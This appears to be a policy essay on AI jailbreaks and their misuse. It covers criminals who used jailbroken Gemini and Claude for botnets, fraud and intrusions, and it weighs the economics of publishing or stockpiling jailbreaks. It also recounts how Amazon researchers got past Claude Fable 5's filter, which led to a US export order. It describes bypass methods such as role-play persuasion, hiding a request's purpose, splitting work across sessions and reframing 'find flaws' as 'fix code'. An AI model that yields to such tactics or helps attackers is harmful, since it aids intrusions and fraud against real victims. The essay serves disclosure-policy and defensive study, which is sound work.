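Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) describes a smaller but more specific case. A Russian man used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini programming tool to run a botnet, a network of infected computers under one person's control. The tool helped him rebuild the botnet's infrastructure in six minutes. He kept his instructions to the model in files he could copy to a new server, so losing a server mattered less to him.

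Although he had got past Gemini's guardrail for routine work, it still blocked one of his more dangerous requests. He asked for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, and Gemini refused, even though he presented it as a test.

Security Boulevard (2026) reports on a Russian speaker, possibly the same man, who had run a small fraud operation for five years and expanded it when he began using a jailbroken Gemini model. His victims were followers of Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the QAnon conspiracy theory. Unlike most cases, this one allows a rough before-and-after comparison, and the model seems to have let him commit more fraud.

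In another intrusion, from December 2025 to early January 2026, a hacker asked Claude to play an "elite hacker" in a simulated bug bounty, a programme in which companies pay people to find flaws. HEAL Security, summarising a Bloomberg report, says that Claude refused at first but complied after repeated persuasion, then produced thousands of detailed reports with ready-to-run scripts. When Claude reached its limits, the hacker turned to ChatGPT. Researchers at the company Gambit analysed the conversation logs, so this account doesn't depend only on Claude's developer.

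Cisco's security research group Talos has studied a larger collection of logs, which hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models to develop attacks and find vulnerabilities, and they bypassed the guardrails easily. This suggests that they found open-weight models less attractive, though convenience may have mattered as much as the models' ability. The logs probably underrepresent the most careful hackers, who are less likely to leave theirs exposed.

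### Anthropic's cases from 2026

The longest list of recent cases is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several did serious harm:

- A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and got into at least 14. From one campaign platform, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then combined stolen data into a dark-web service where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name.
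- Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- A group that Anthropic connects to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it.

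People in these cases did harm using a guarded model, but not all of that harm depended on a jailbreak. The French-speaking activist worked entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, and mixed this traffic with the key owners' own. Stolen keys get around access controls and make bans less effective, but they don't by themselves stop the model from refusing. Some of the work, such as organising data or researching a company, may also look harmless enough for a guardrail to allow.

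Google's experience is similar. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that an Iranian-backed group used Gemini and other models to research victims and write phishing emails tailored to them. In SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Google describes malware that prompts Gemini for new code during an attack. A request for a short piece of code may look innocent if it doesn't include the code's purpose.

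Guardrails made a visible difference in at least two of Anthropic's cases. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used claims from anonymous sources instead. In Yemen, guardrails blocked many requests from a group developing guided rockets and missiles, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but by the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation software that it could use without Claude.

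Anthropic found no such misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. The company points out that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful hacking. The safeguards may partly explain the lack of misuse, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only part of the last three months of the period, and Anthropic restricted the Mythos models to selected partners. Attackers also had less need of the newest models when older ones were already helping them steal data.

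### Why the cases are hard to add up

Known cases leave out misuse that nobody noticed. In a separate analysis of hacking, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which excludes anyone who avoided detection. The most skilled attackers are probably the best at avoiding it. A rise in bans could mean that misuse has increased or that detection has improved. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report were the most notable and novel, not typical misuse.

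Other biases make misuse look more damaging than it was. A reported case shows that an attacker used a model, but not that the attacker needed it. In the earlier formula q × (M − S), a case gives some information about M, the harm done with the model's help, but seldom any about S, the harm the same attacker would have done with the best substitute. Anthropic tries to judge the uplift from an attack's speed, scale and depth, but it has to estimate what would have happened without AI.

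The techniques in Anthropic's hacking cases were mostly familiar ones, such as using stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched systems, but AI reduced the labour they required. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes one hacker who used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. If such estimates are right, S is well below M for attackers who lack time or staff, even when they learn nothing new from the model. A guardrail that blocked this kind of help could prevent harm by making attackers do more of the work themselves.

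### The trial with novices

An experiment can measure what would have happened without a model by giving the model to some people and not others. The one randomised laboratory trial of this kind in biology had 153 novices attempt a core sequence of laboratory tasks. Of those who had a language model, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't.

This is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't establish that the models were useless. If the two groups were about the same size, only about four people succeeded with a model and five without. A standard calculation then gives a 95% confidence interval for the model's effect from about 9 percentage points worse to about 6 points better, so the trial can't rule out that the model nearly doubled the success rate.

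The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, and no equivalent trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. Anthropic says its evaluations of two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed that the models couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It considers today's models more capable and has strengthened their safeguards. Neither the trial nor those evaluations can rule out substantial uplift from a jailbroken current model.

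The trial also has little bearing on hacking, where an AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself, as Claude did for GTG-1002. A novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, and can fail at it even with good instructions.

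## Does publishing a jailbreak make misuse more likely?

Boko Haram's commanders learned to jailbreak chatbots from foreign trainers. Many people could learn to do the same from social media, where hackers and researchers often post the jailbreaks they find. The harm a post does depends on who reads it, how long the technique keeps working, and whether the finder could have told the developer privately instead, which is more difficult than it may seem.

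### What a published jailbreak gives an attacker

Almost anyone can copy a published jailbreak, even if finding it took skill, time or money. On a well-defended model, copying one may save more than $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

If someone publishes a jailbreak without first warning the developer, the developer learns of it when everyone else does, and anyone can use it until a repair is ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could spend this time collecting dangerous information from the model. Attackers would still have that information after the model is repaired.

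A published jailbreak can also work on several companies' models at once. Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* describes a technique from the security firm HiddenLayer that worked on nearly every major model at the time, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When one company fixes its model, the other companies' models stay vulnerable.

Publishing a jailbreak probably adds less risk when the model is open-weight, because attackers can remove its refusal training anyway. Pliny posted a jailbreak of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models within about a day of their release in August 2025, according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI was running a $500,000 contest for reports of new risks in these models, and posting publicly probably hurt his chances of a prize.

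### Why publication may do little harm, or some good

The most capable attackers don't need published jailbreaks. The spies who misused Claude Code in 2025 built their own system for splitting attacks into innocent-looking tasks. If such groups already have equally good techniques, a published jailbreak mainly helps less skilled people, who may not be able to do as much with it.

Publishing a jailbreak can also embarrass a developer into acting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some people who find jailbreaks publish them for this reason when private reporting fails. But embarrassment doesn't work reliably. The techniques FAR.AI combined to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were already public.

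Publishing jailbreak results also helps the public judge a company's safety claims. Customers and legislators can't do this if the company holds all the evidence, but they rarely need the working prompt. FAR.AI, for example, published how often its attacks succeeded but withheld some of the attacks. Readers then have to trust the tester, unless a second tester gets access to the same material.

Nobody appears to have compared misuse before and after a jailbreak became public, but an invented example can show which factors matter. Suppose 20 skilled attackers already know a technique, and the developer would take 90 days to discover it unaided. If the finder publishes it, 500 copycats start using it too. We can measure exposure in attacker-days, the number of people who can use the technique multiplied by the number of days it works.

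| What the finder does | People who can use it | Days until repair | Attacker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Publishes, and the developer is quick | 520 | 3 | 1,560 |
| Publishes, and the developer is slow | 520 | 10 | 5,200 |
| Reports privately, and the developer acts | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Reports privately, and the developer ignores it | 20 | 90 | 1,800 |

A private report that leads to a repair is by far the best outcome, even if the repair takes ten days. Publishing is worse than silence if the repair takes longer than about three and a half days. But in the table, a copycat counts the same as a skilled attacker. If a skilled attacker does more than about three times as much harm as a copycat, publishing is better than silence even when the repair takes ten days.

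Publishing a jailbreak makes misuse more likely than reporting it privately to a developer who will act on it. Compared with staying silent, or sending a report that nobody answers, publishing could make misuse more or less likely.

### How long published jailbreaks keep working

The most systematic data on how jailbreaks spread is old, covering December 2022 to December 2023. For *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online in that period. They identified 131 clusters of similar prompts, and 28 user accounts that kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Sharing was moving from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, where newcomers could find them more easily. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

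More recent evidence is patchy. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the DAN prompts had become less effective, although one product was still vulnerable to an old trick for extracting training data. Pliny told VentureBeat around the time of GPT-4o that, to his knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He said that when someone told him a prompt had stopped working, he could revive it by retrying it a few times or changing a few words. This is his own account, and it predates the classifiers that developers now use to protect their best models.

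A jailbreak can also become less effective without anyone reporting it to the developer. The security firm Adversa AI found a way to make Gemini give prohibited answers about weapons. According to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), the firm didn't notify Google, because Google's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. By August 2026, the technique was much less effective. Adversa doesn't know whether Google updated its filters, changed the model, or did both.

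How long a jailbreak works therefore seems to depend heavily on the developer. An exact copy of an old prompt may fail while a variation still works, so it is hard to give a single figure.

### When an attacker gains by waiting

People who want to profit from a jailbreak have a reason to keep it secret. Using it makes it easier for others to discover, and it would be worth more on a more capable model, which may come out later. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from 2026, models the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it for later with simple mathematics.

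The attacker can use the jailbreak now or wait Δ months. Its half-life, h, is the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. It might stop working because the developer improved its filters, because somebody else reported it, or because it failed on newer models. The chance that it survives the wait is

2^(−Δ/h).

Meanwhile models improve. Let τ be the number of months it takes their capability to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Relative to using it today, its value after Δ months is 1 + Δ/τ, if it still works. The expected value of waiting is therefore

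U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Each further month of waiting brings a chance of losing the jailbreak and a gain from better models. At first the gain may be larger, but it shrinks in relative terms as the value grows. The best moment to use the jailbreak is when the two are equal, which happens after

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ months,

or immediately if this number is negative. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, waiting pays only if the half-life is longer than 0.69τ. For τ the essay uses 4.3 months, which is roughly how long the "time horizon" of leading models takes to double. This is a measure from the research organisation METR, based on how long the tasks that a model can complete would take a skilled person. With that figure, an attacker should wait if the half-life is longer than about three months.

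| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to use it | Chance that it still works then | Expected value (using it today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Now | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | After 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | After 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | After 30 months | 42% | 3.35 |

The essay compares jailbreaks with zero-day exploits, which attack software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. It cites an estimate that these exploits survive for a median of about five years. According to the formula, a jailbreak with a half-life that long would be worth saving for almost seven years. Few criminals would wait that long, but the formula ignores the need for money now and the risk of arrest in the meantime.

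The result also depends on how value grows. If the value of misuse doubled along with capability, instead of rising by a fixed amount, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would always gain by waiting longer. If value levelled off, there would be less reason to wait. Assuming that a jailbreak's chance of survival declines smoothly is another simplification, because a new model often arrives with new guardrails, and a saved jailbreak may fail on the model the attacker was waiting for. Attackers can also compromise between using a jailbreak now and saving it, by using it rarely enough to avoid attention.

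Even so, the basic incentive is plausible, and public jailbreaks are only the ones people were willing to reveal. Well-funded groups may hold better ones, and some skilled attackers may not have tried yet because earlier models weren't useful enough to them. A model that resists every public technique may therefore be less secure than it looks. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it doesn't identify any, and the criminals in the documented cases evidently didn't wait to use theirs.

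In the model, disclosure may also have a benefit. If other people find and report the same technique, its half-life falls. Cutting the half-life from 12 months to 6 reduces the most an attacker can expect to gain from 1.90 to 1.22. It also shortens the best wait from 13 months to about 4, so some attackers would strike sooner. A private report would have the same effect as a public one if it led to a repair.

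### Why Pliny kept a jailbreak to himself

Pliny usually publishes his jailbreaks immediately, as he did with Grok 4.5 in July 2026. But on 24 July he announced that he was withholding what he claimed was a universal technique, partly because he feared that releasing it would lead to more model bans. The US order had taken Fable 5 offline six weeks earlier.

In the toy model, a stockpiler keeps a jailbreak secret so that developers won't fix it. Pliny's reason was nearly the opposite, because he worried that a government would take away the whole model. If reporting a jailbreak can get a model banned, people who like using that model have a reason to stay quiet about its weaknesses, and its developer may hear about fewer of them.

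No independent tester appears to have confirmed that the technique works, and there seems to be no public record of what happened to it, so it is weak evidence about the state of guardrails. If the technique is real, his silence protects people only until someone else finds it.

### What happens to a private report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have no good alternative to publishing. Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper has struggled to report a jailbreak himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. But much of what they describe is in the companies' published terms.

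Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where such programmes exist. Google says that fixing these problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. When the two researchers tried the buttons, they found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the technique that produced it, and receives no confirmation that anyone will look at the report.

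xAI's bounty programme refers reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

The exclusion of jailbreaks doesn't fully explain xAI's silence. In June 2026 Adversa reported a way to make Grok send a user's conversation, name and approximate location to an attacker. This was a prompt injection, and security programmes normally cover the theft of user data. According to Xakep, xAI accepted and confirmed the report but didn't answer follow-up messages on 4 and 10 August, and hadn't fixed the problem by the end of that month. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* also reports that Grok was still leaking data when the attack became public.

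OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks through bug bounties. Anthropic began its programme in 2024 by invitation only, and in a later round it invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the terms of the bounties covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must first accept the researcher, who then signs a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

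Confidentiality is useful because it stops people from publishing a dangerous technique before the developer has fixed the weakness it exploits, but an agreement that never expires goes well beyond that purpose. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who reject these terms have few other options. In 2024 Anthropic invited anyone to email it about safety problems, but a researcher who does so has no agreed date for publication.

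The companies that receive the reports also grade them. Anthropic sets awards at its own discretion, using an internal scale for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers, who like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, have an incentive to rate a successful jailbreak as minor.

Researchers may face legal risks too. Testing a model for harmful answers generally violates its terms of use, and the promises that protect security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also makes companies reluctant to acknowledge reports, because a written record might later help someone prove negligence. They may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether a company fails to acknowledge a report for this reason or because its safety team is understaffed.

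### How software companies handle disclosure, and where the comparison fails

Software companies and researchers argued for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder typically keeps a flaw secret for a few months. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can tell them all. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It also publishes an advisory after the repair, so no company can keep a flaw secret forever.

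Institutions for handling software flaws are still growing. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI has a five-stage plan for handling such flaws, under which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Jailbreaks of AI models have no comparable clearinghouse.

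Copying the software system would not solve everything, because jailbreaks differ from software flaws in several ways.

A software fix usually changes the faulty code, and anyone can check whether the old attack still works. But a developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave many variations open, so publishing the technique after the fix can still help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. How much detail a researcher can safely publish depends on whether the developer has used such a method.

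The public also has less use for the details of a jailbreak. People who read an advisory about a software flaw can install an update or switch off a feature, but someone who reads about a jailbreak can't stop a stranger from using it. Businesses and governments need to know how secure a model is, but they would usually learn enough from a description of the results.

Evidence of a jailbreak can be dangerous. A convincing report of a weapons jailbreak may contain instructions for a weapon. Evidence that a model generates child sexual abuse material is worse still, because possessing it may be a crime.

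Jailbreaks are easier to deal with than software vulnerabilities in one respect. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can protect every user at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install the patch. This is an argument for keeping jailbreaks secret for less time before publishing them, except with open-weight models.

### Attempts to build a better route

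After the June order, Anthropic opened a more permissive programme that accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Participants may publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. However, the programme pays nothing and covers only one model and one field.

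Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this programme and the secretive one for weapons to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk, and the timing supports them. But there is also a reasonable case for more secrecy about biological weapons, because a single leak could do irreversible harm. That risk would justify withholding prompts and answers for a long time, but not forbidding researchers to mention that they found a jailbreak.

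Other researchers are trying to make reporting simpler. Longpre and Appel (2025) warned in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one of the affected developers. They proposed a central body to pass reports on. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions, so anyone warning several organisations had to fill in several very different ones. Only two forms had a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said this was critical for prioritising them.

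FLARE-AI is free software that replaces these forms with one:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the software directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report.
2. The reporter describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, and the answers to the first questions determine which others appear.
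3. The software produces a standardised report and suggests who should receive it, based on the models it names.
4. The reporter can download the report or send it to any number of developers, databases and coordinators, including the CERT Coordination Center. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy.

FLARE-AI would have made it easier to warn every company affected by HiddenLayer's technique. It would not have made xAI answer Barton-Cooper, since it can't require a response. Sending a working jailbreak to many recipients also creates more places it could leak from. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* mentions two further worries, that irrelevant reports will flood the system and that no official body backs it. A proposed US law could help with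 the second by having NIST, the US standards agency, write rules for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade every report on the same published scale, and inform all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited period to make repairs. Afterwards, the researcher could publish an account of the work and collect a reward jointly funded by the developers.

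A clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. The clearinghouse would also need a policy for developers who miss the repair deadline. Releasing the technique anyway would help attackers, but staying silent would let developers suppress a finding by doing nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose publishing how long each model's repairs take. A clearinghouse could use those figures to expose a slow developer without revealing how to break its model.

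## What happened when a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past one of Claude Fable 5's guardrails. There was no clearinghouse for jailbreaks at the time. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary. By the next night, Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone to comply with a government order it thought was mistaken.

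### A public model and its unfiltered twin

Anthropic calls its most capable class of models Mythos. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, Nolan (2026) writes that the company at first judged such models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

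Anthropic announced both models on 9 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters, went to the partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company notified the government several times before the launch and heard no objection.

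The filter mattered a lot because the model behind it was far better at hacking than anything Anthropic had offered the public before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% of 250 for Claude Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so these aren't success rates against real users. Fable 5 hands such requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that it gave hackers no advantage over that older model, but this holds only if the filter catches the requests.

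The filter was better at detecting long projects than single requests. On another exploit test it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns. An outside tester, 10a Labs, found that the filter detected a ransomware project once enough of the pieces had appeared together. A short request that looks like ordinary programming gives such a filter much less evidence.

### What testers had found before the launch

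Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The system card describes how some testers did.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final cybersecurity safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single exchanges, which later sometimes worked for several harmful steps in a row |
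| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five more on another method | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
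| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their own safeguards |

Human testers spent most of their hours attacking a stand-in for Fable 5. The bounty hunters also couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do. Even so, the results support Anthropic's claim that these safeguards were much stronger than its earlier ones.

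The UK institute's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's later claim, in its 12 June statement, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The institute had a technique that drew answers to hacking questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it worked on more than one narrow behaviour.

Whether the two accounts conflict depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. In the launch announcement, Anthropic defined it as one that lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards were not there. The system card similarly defines it as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. The institute's technique did neither, so Anthropic's claim was true by these definitions. The technique worked for single exchanges, only sometimes for several steps, and not reliably for a complete long task, which a serious attack requires.

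But the wording had become more flattering in three days. At launch, Anthropic said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks "so far", and that the UK institute had made progress towards one. The 12 June statement left out the restriction to long tasks and the institute's progress. It also described a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a method that unblocks a wide range of hacking capabilities. The institute's technique comes closer to fitting that description. The institute was still modifying the attack when the model went public, and thought the changes might make it work on long tasks.

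The institute warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by the hours it took to break the safeguards, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Those hours can still be compared with Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would last several days. For single exchanges, the safeguards lasted much less than that, while for complete long tasks they had not been broken by launch.

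### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a technique that works on nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It also said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

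The two sides disagreed partly about the meaning of "jailbreak", which OpenAI uses for just this, talking a model out of its refusals. Outsiders could not easily check the rest of the dispute. Pliny offered screenshots, and Anthropic offered its own review of recent usage, which found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Many people assumed the safeguards had been broken. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

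### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's finding was less spectacular but had much larger consequences. The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who argued in July that strict filters slow defenders down. Anthropic had privately sent her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. Her June essay for Luta Security, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes the experiment as follows.

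1. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws, and wrote new code in which they planted flaws deliberately.
2. They told three Claude models (Fable 5, Mythos and Opus) to check this code for security flaws, which Fable 5 declined to do.
3. They asked the models to fix the code instead, and Fable 5 complied.
4. Through several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

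In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic adds that the model found several vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. This fits Moussouris's account, because developers usually test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw, and a script that does so also demonstrates the attack. Breaking into someone's network would take much more than such a demonstration.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. The company said in its June statement that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. The comparison is therefore fair, because an attacker would not have had to jailbreak those models too.

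If Anthropic's results are right, the technique gave attackers nothing new in the cases the researchers tried. But weaker models could also find the flaws in those cases, so the experiment could not show whether Fable 5 would find very difficult flaws when asked to fix unfamiliar code. Those are the flaws Anthropic most wants to keep it from finding for the general public. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but that is less reassuring if nobody tried the technique on a problem that required such an ability. Neither side appears to have published a test of this kind.

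### From a phone call to an export ban

It is not entirely clear how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who say it happened almost by accident. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it in a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

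Other accounts differ. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source says the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Fortune (2026) said it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. It was apparently not the only company to raise concerns. Axios reports calls from at least five others, and Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, cites one unnamed source who says Jassy was among several technology leaders who voiced concerns.

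The accounts of Friday 12 June conflict more seriously. In *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), three unnamed officials describe a frantic, day-long effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An official told Axios that the talks had gone on for hours by early Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Each source had a reason to make their own side look patient or surprised. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had only about a day to respond.

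The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., and the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

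According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that weren't designed for models used over the internet.

### Why the government acted

David Sacks, a White House adviser, publicly gave the government's reasons the next day. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government had then imposed the controls "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

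The warning was credible because it came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the model went offline. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at the finding and that officials felt they had "proof". The agency could presumably confirm that the technique worked, but whether it also judged that the technique would help an attacker is not public.

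The model's power was a further reason for caution. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. On this view, it doesn't matter that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because getting past Fable 5's guardrails might give an attacker the greater abilities of Mythos. If rewording a refused request had gotten past the filter once, officials had reason to ask what else rewording could unlock, and nobody could tell them within a few hours. Officials could restore access to the model later, whereas a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would be irreversible.

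Officials also thought Anthropic was too relaxed. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. By the officials' account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Asking for more information was reasonable if, as Anthropic's side says, the government had given no details. But Anthropic already knew about the technique from Amazon, so it could have offered a temporary fix without waiting for the government's evidence.

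The evidence for another possible reason is weak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but doesn't identify the group or explain how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised the matter with it.

### What the critics answered

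Anthropic objected mainly that the finding was too narrow to justify a recall. The company said it had seen no jailbreak that led to a harmful result, only harmless answers and minor findings. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, developers could hardly release new models.

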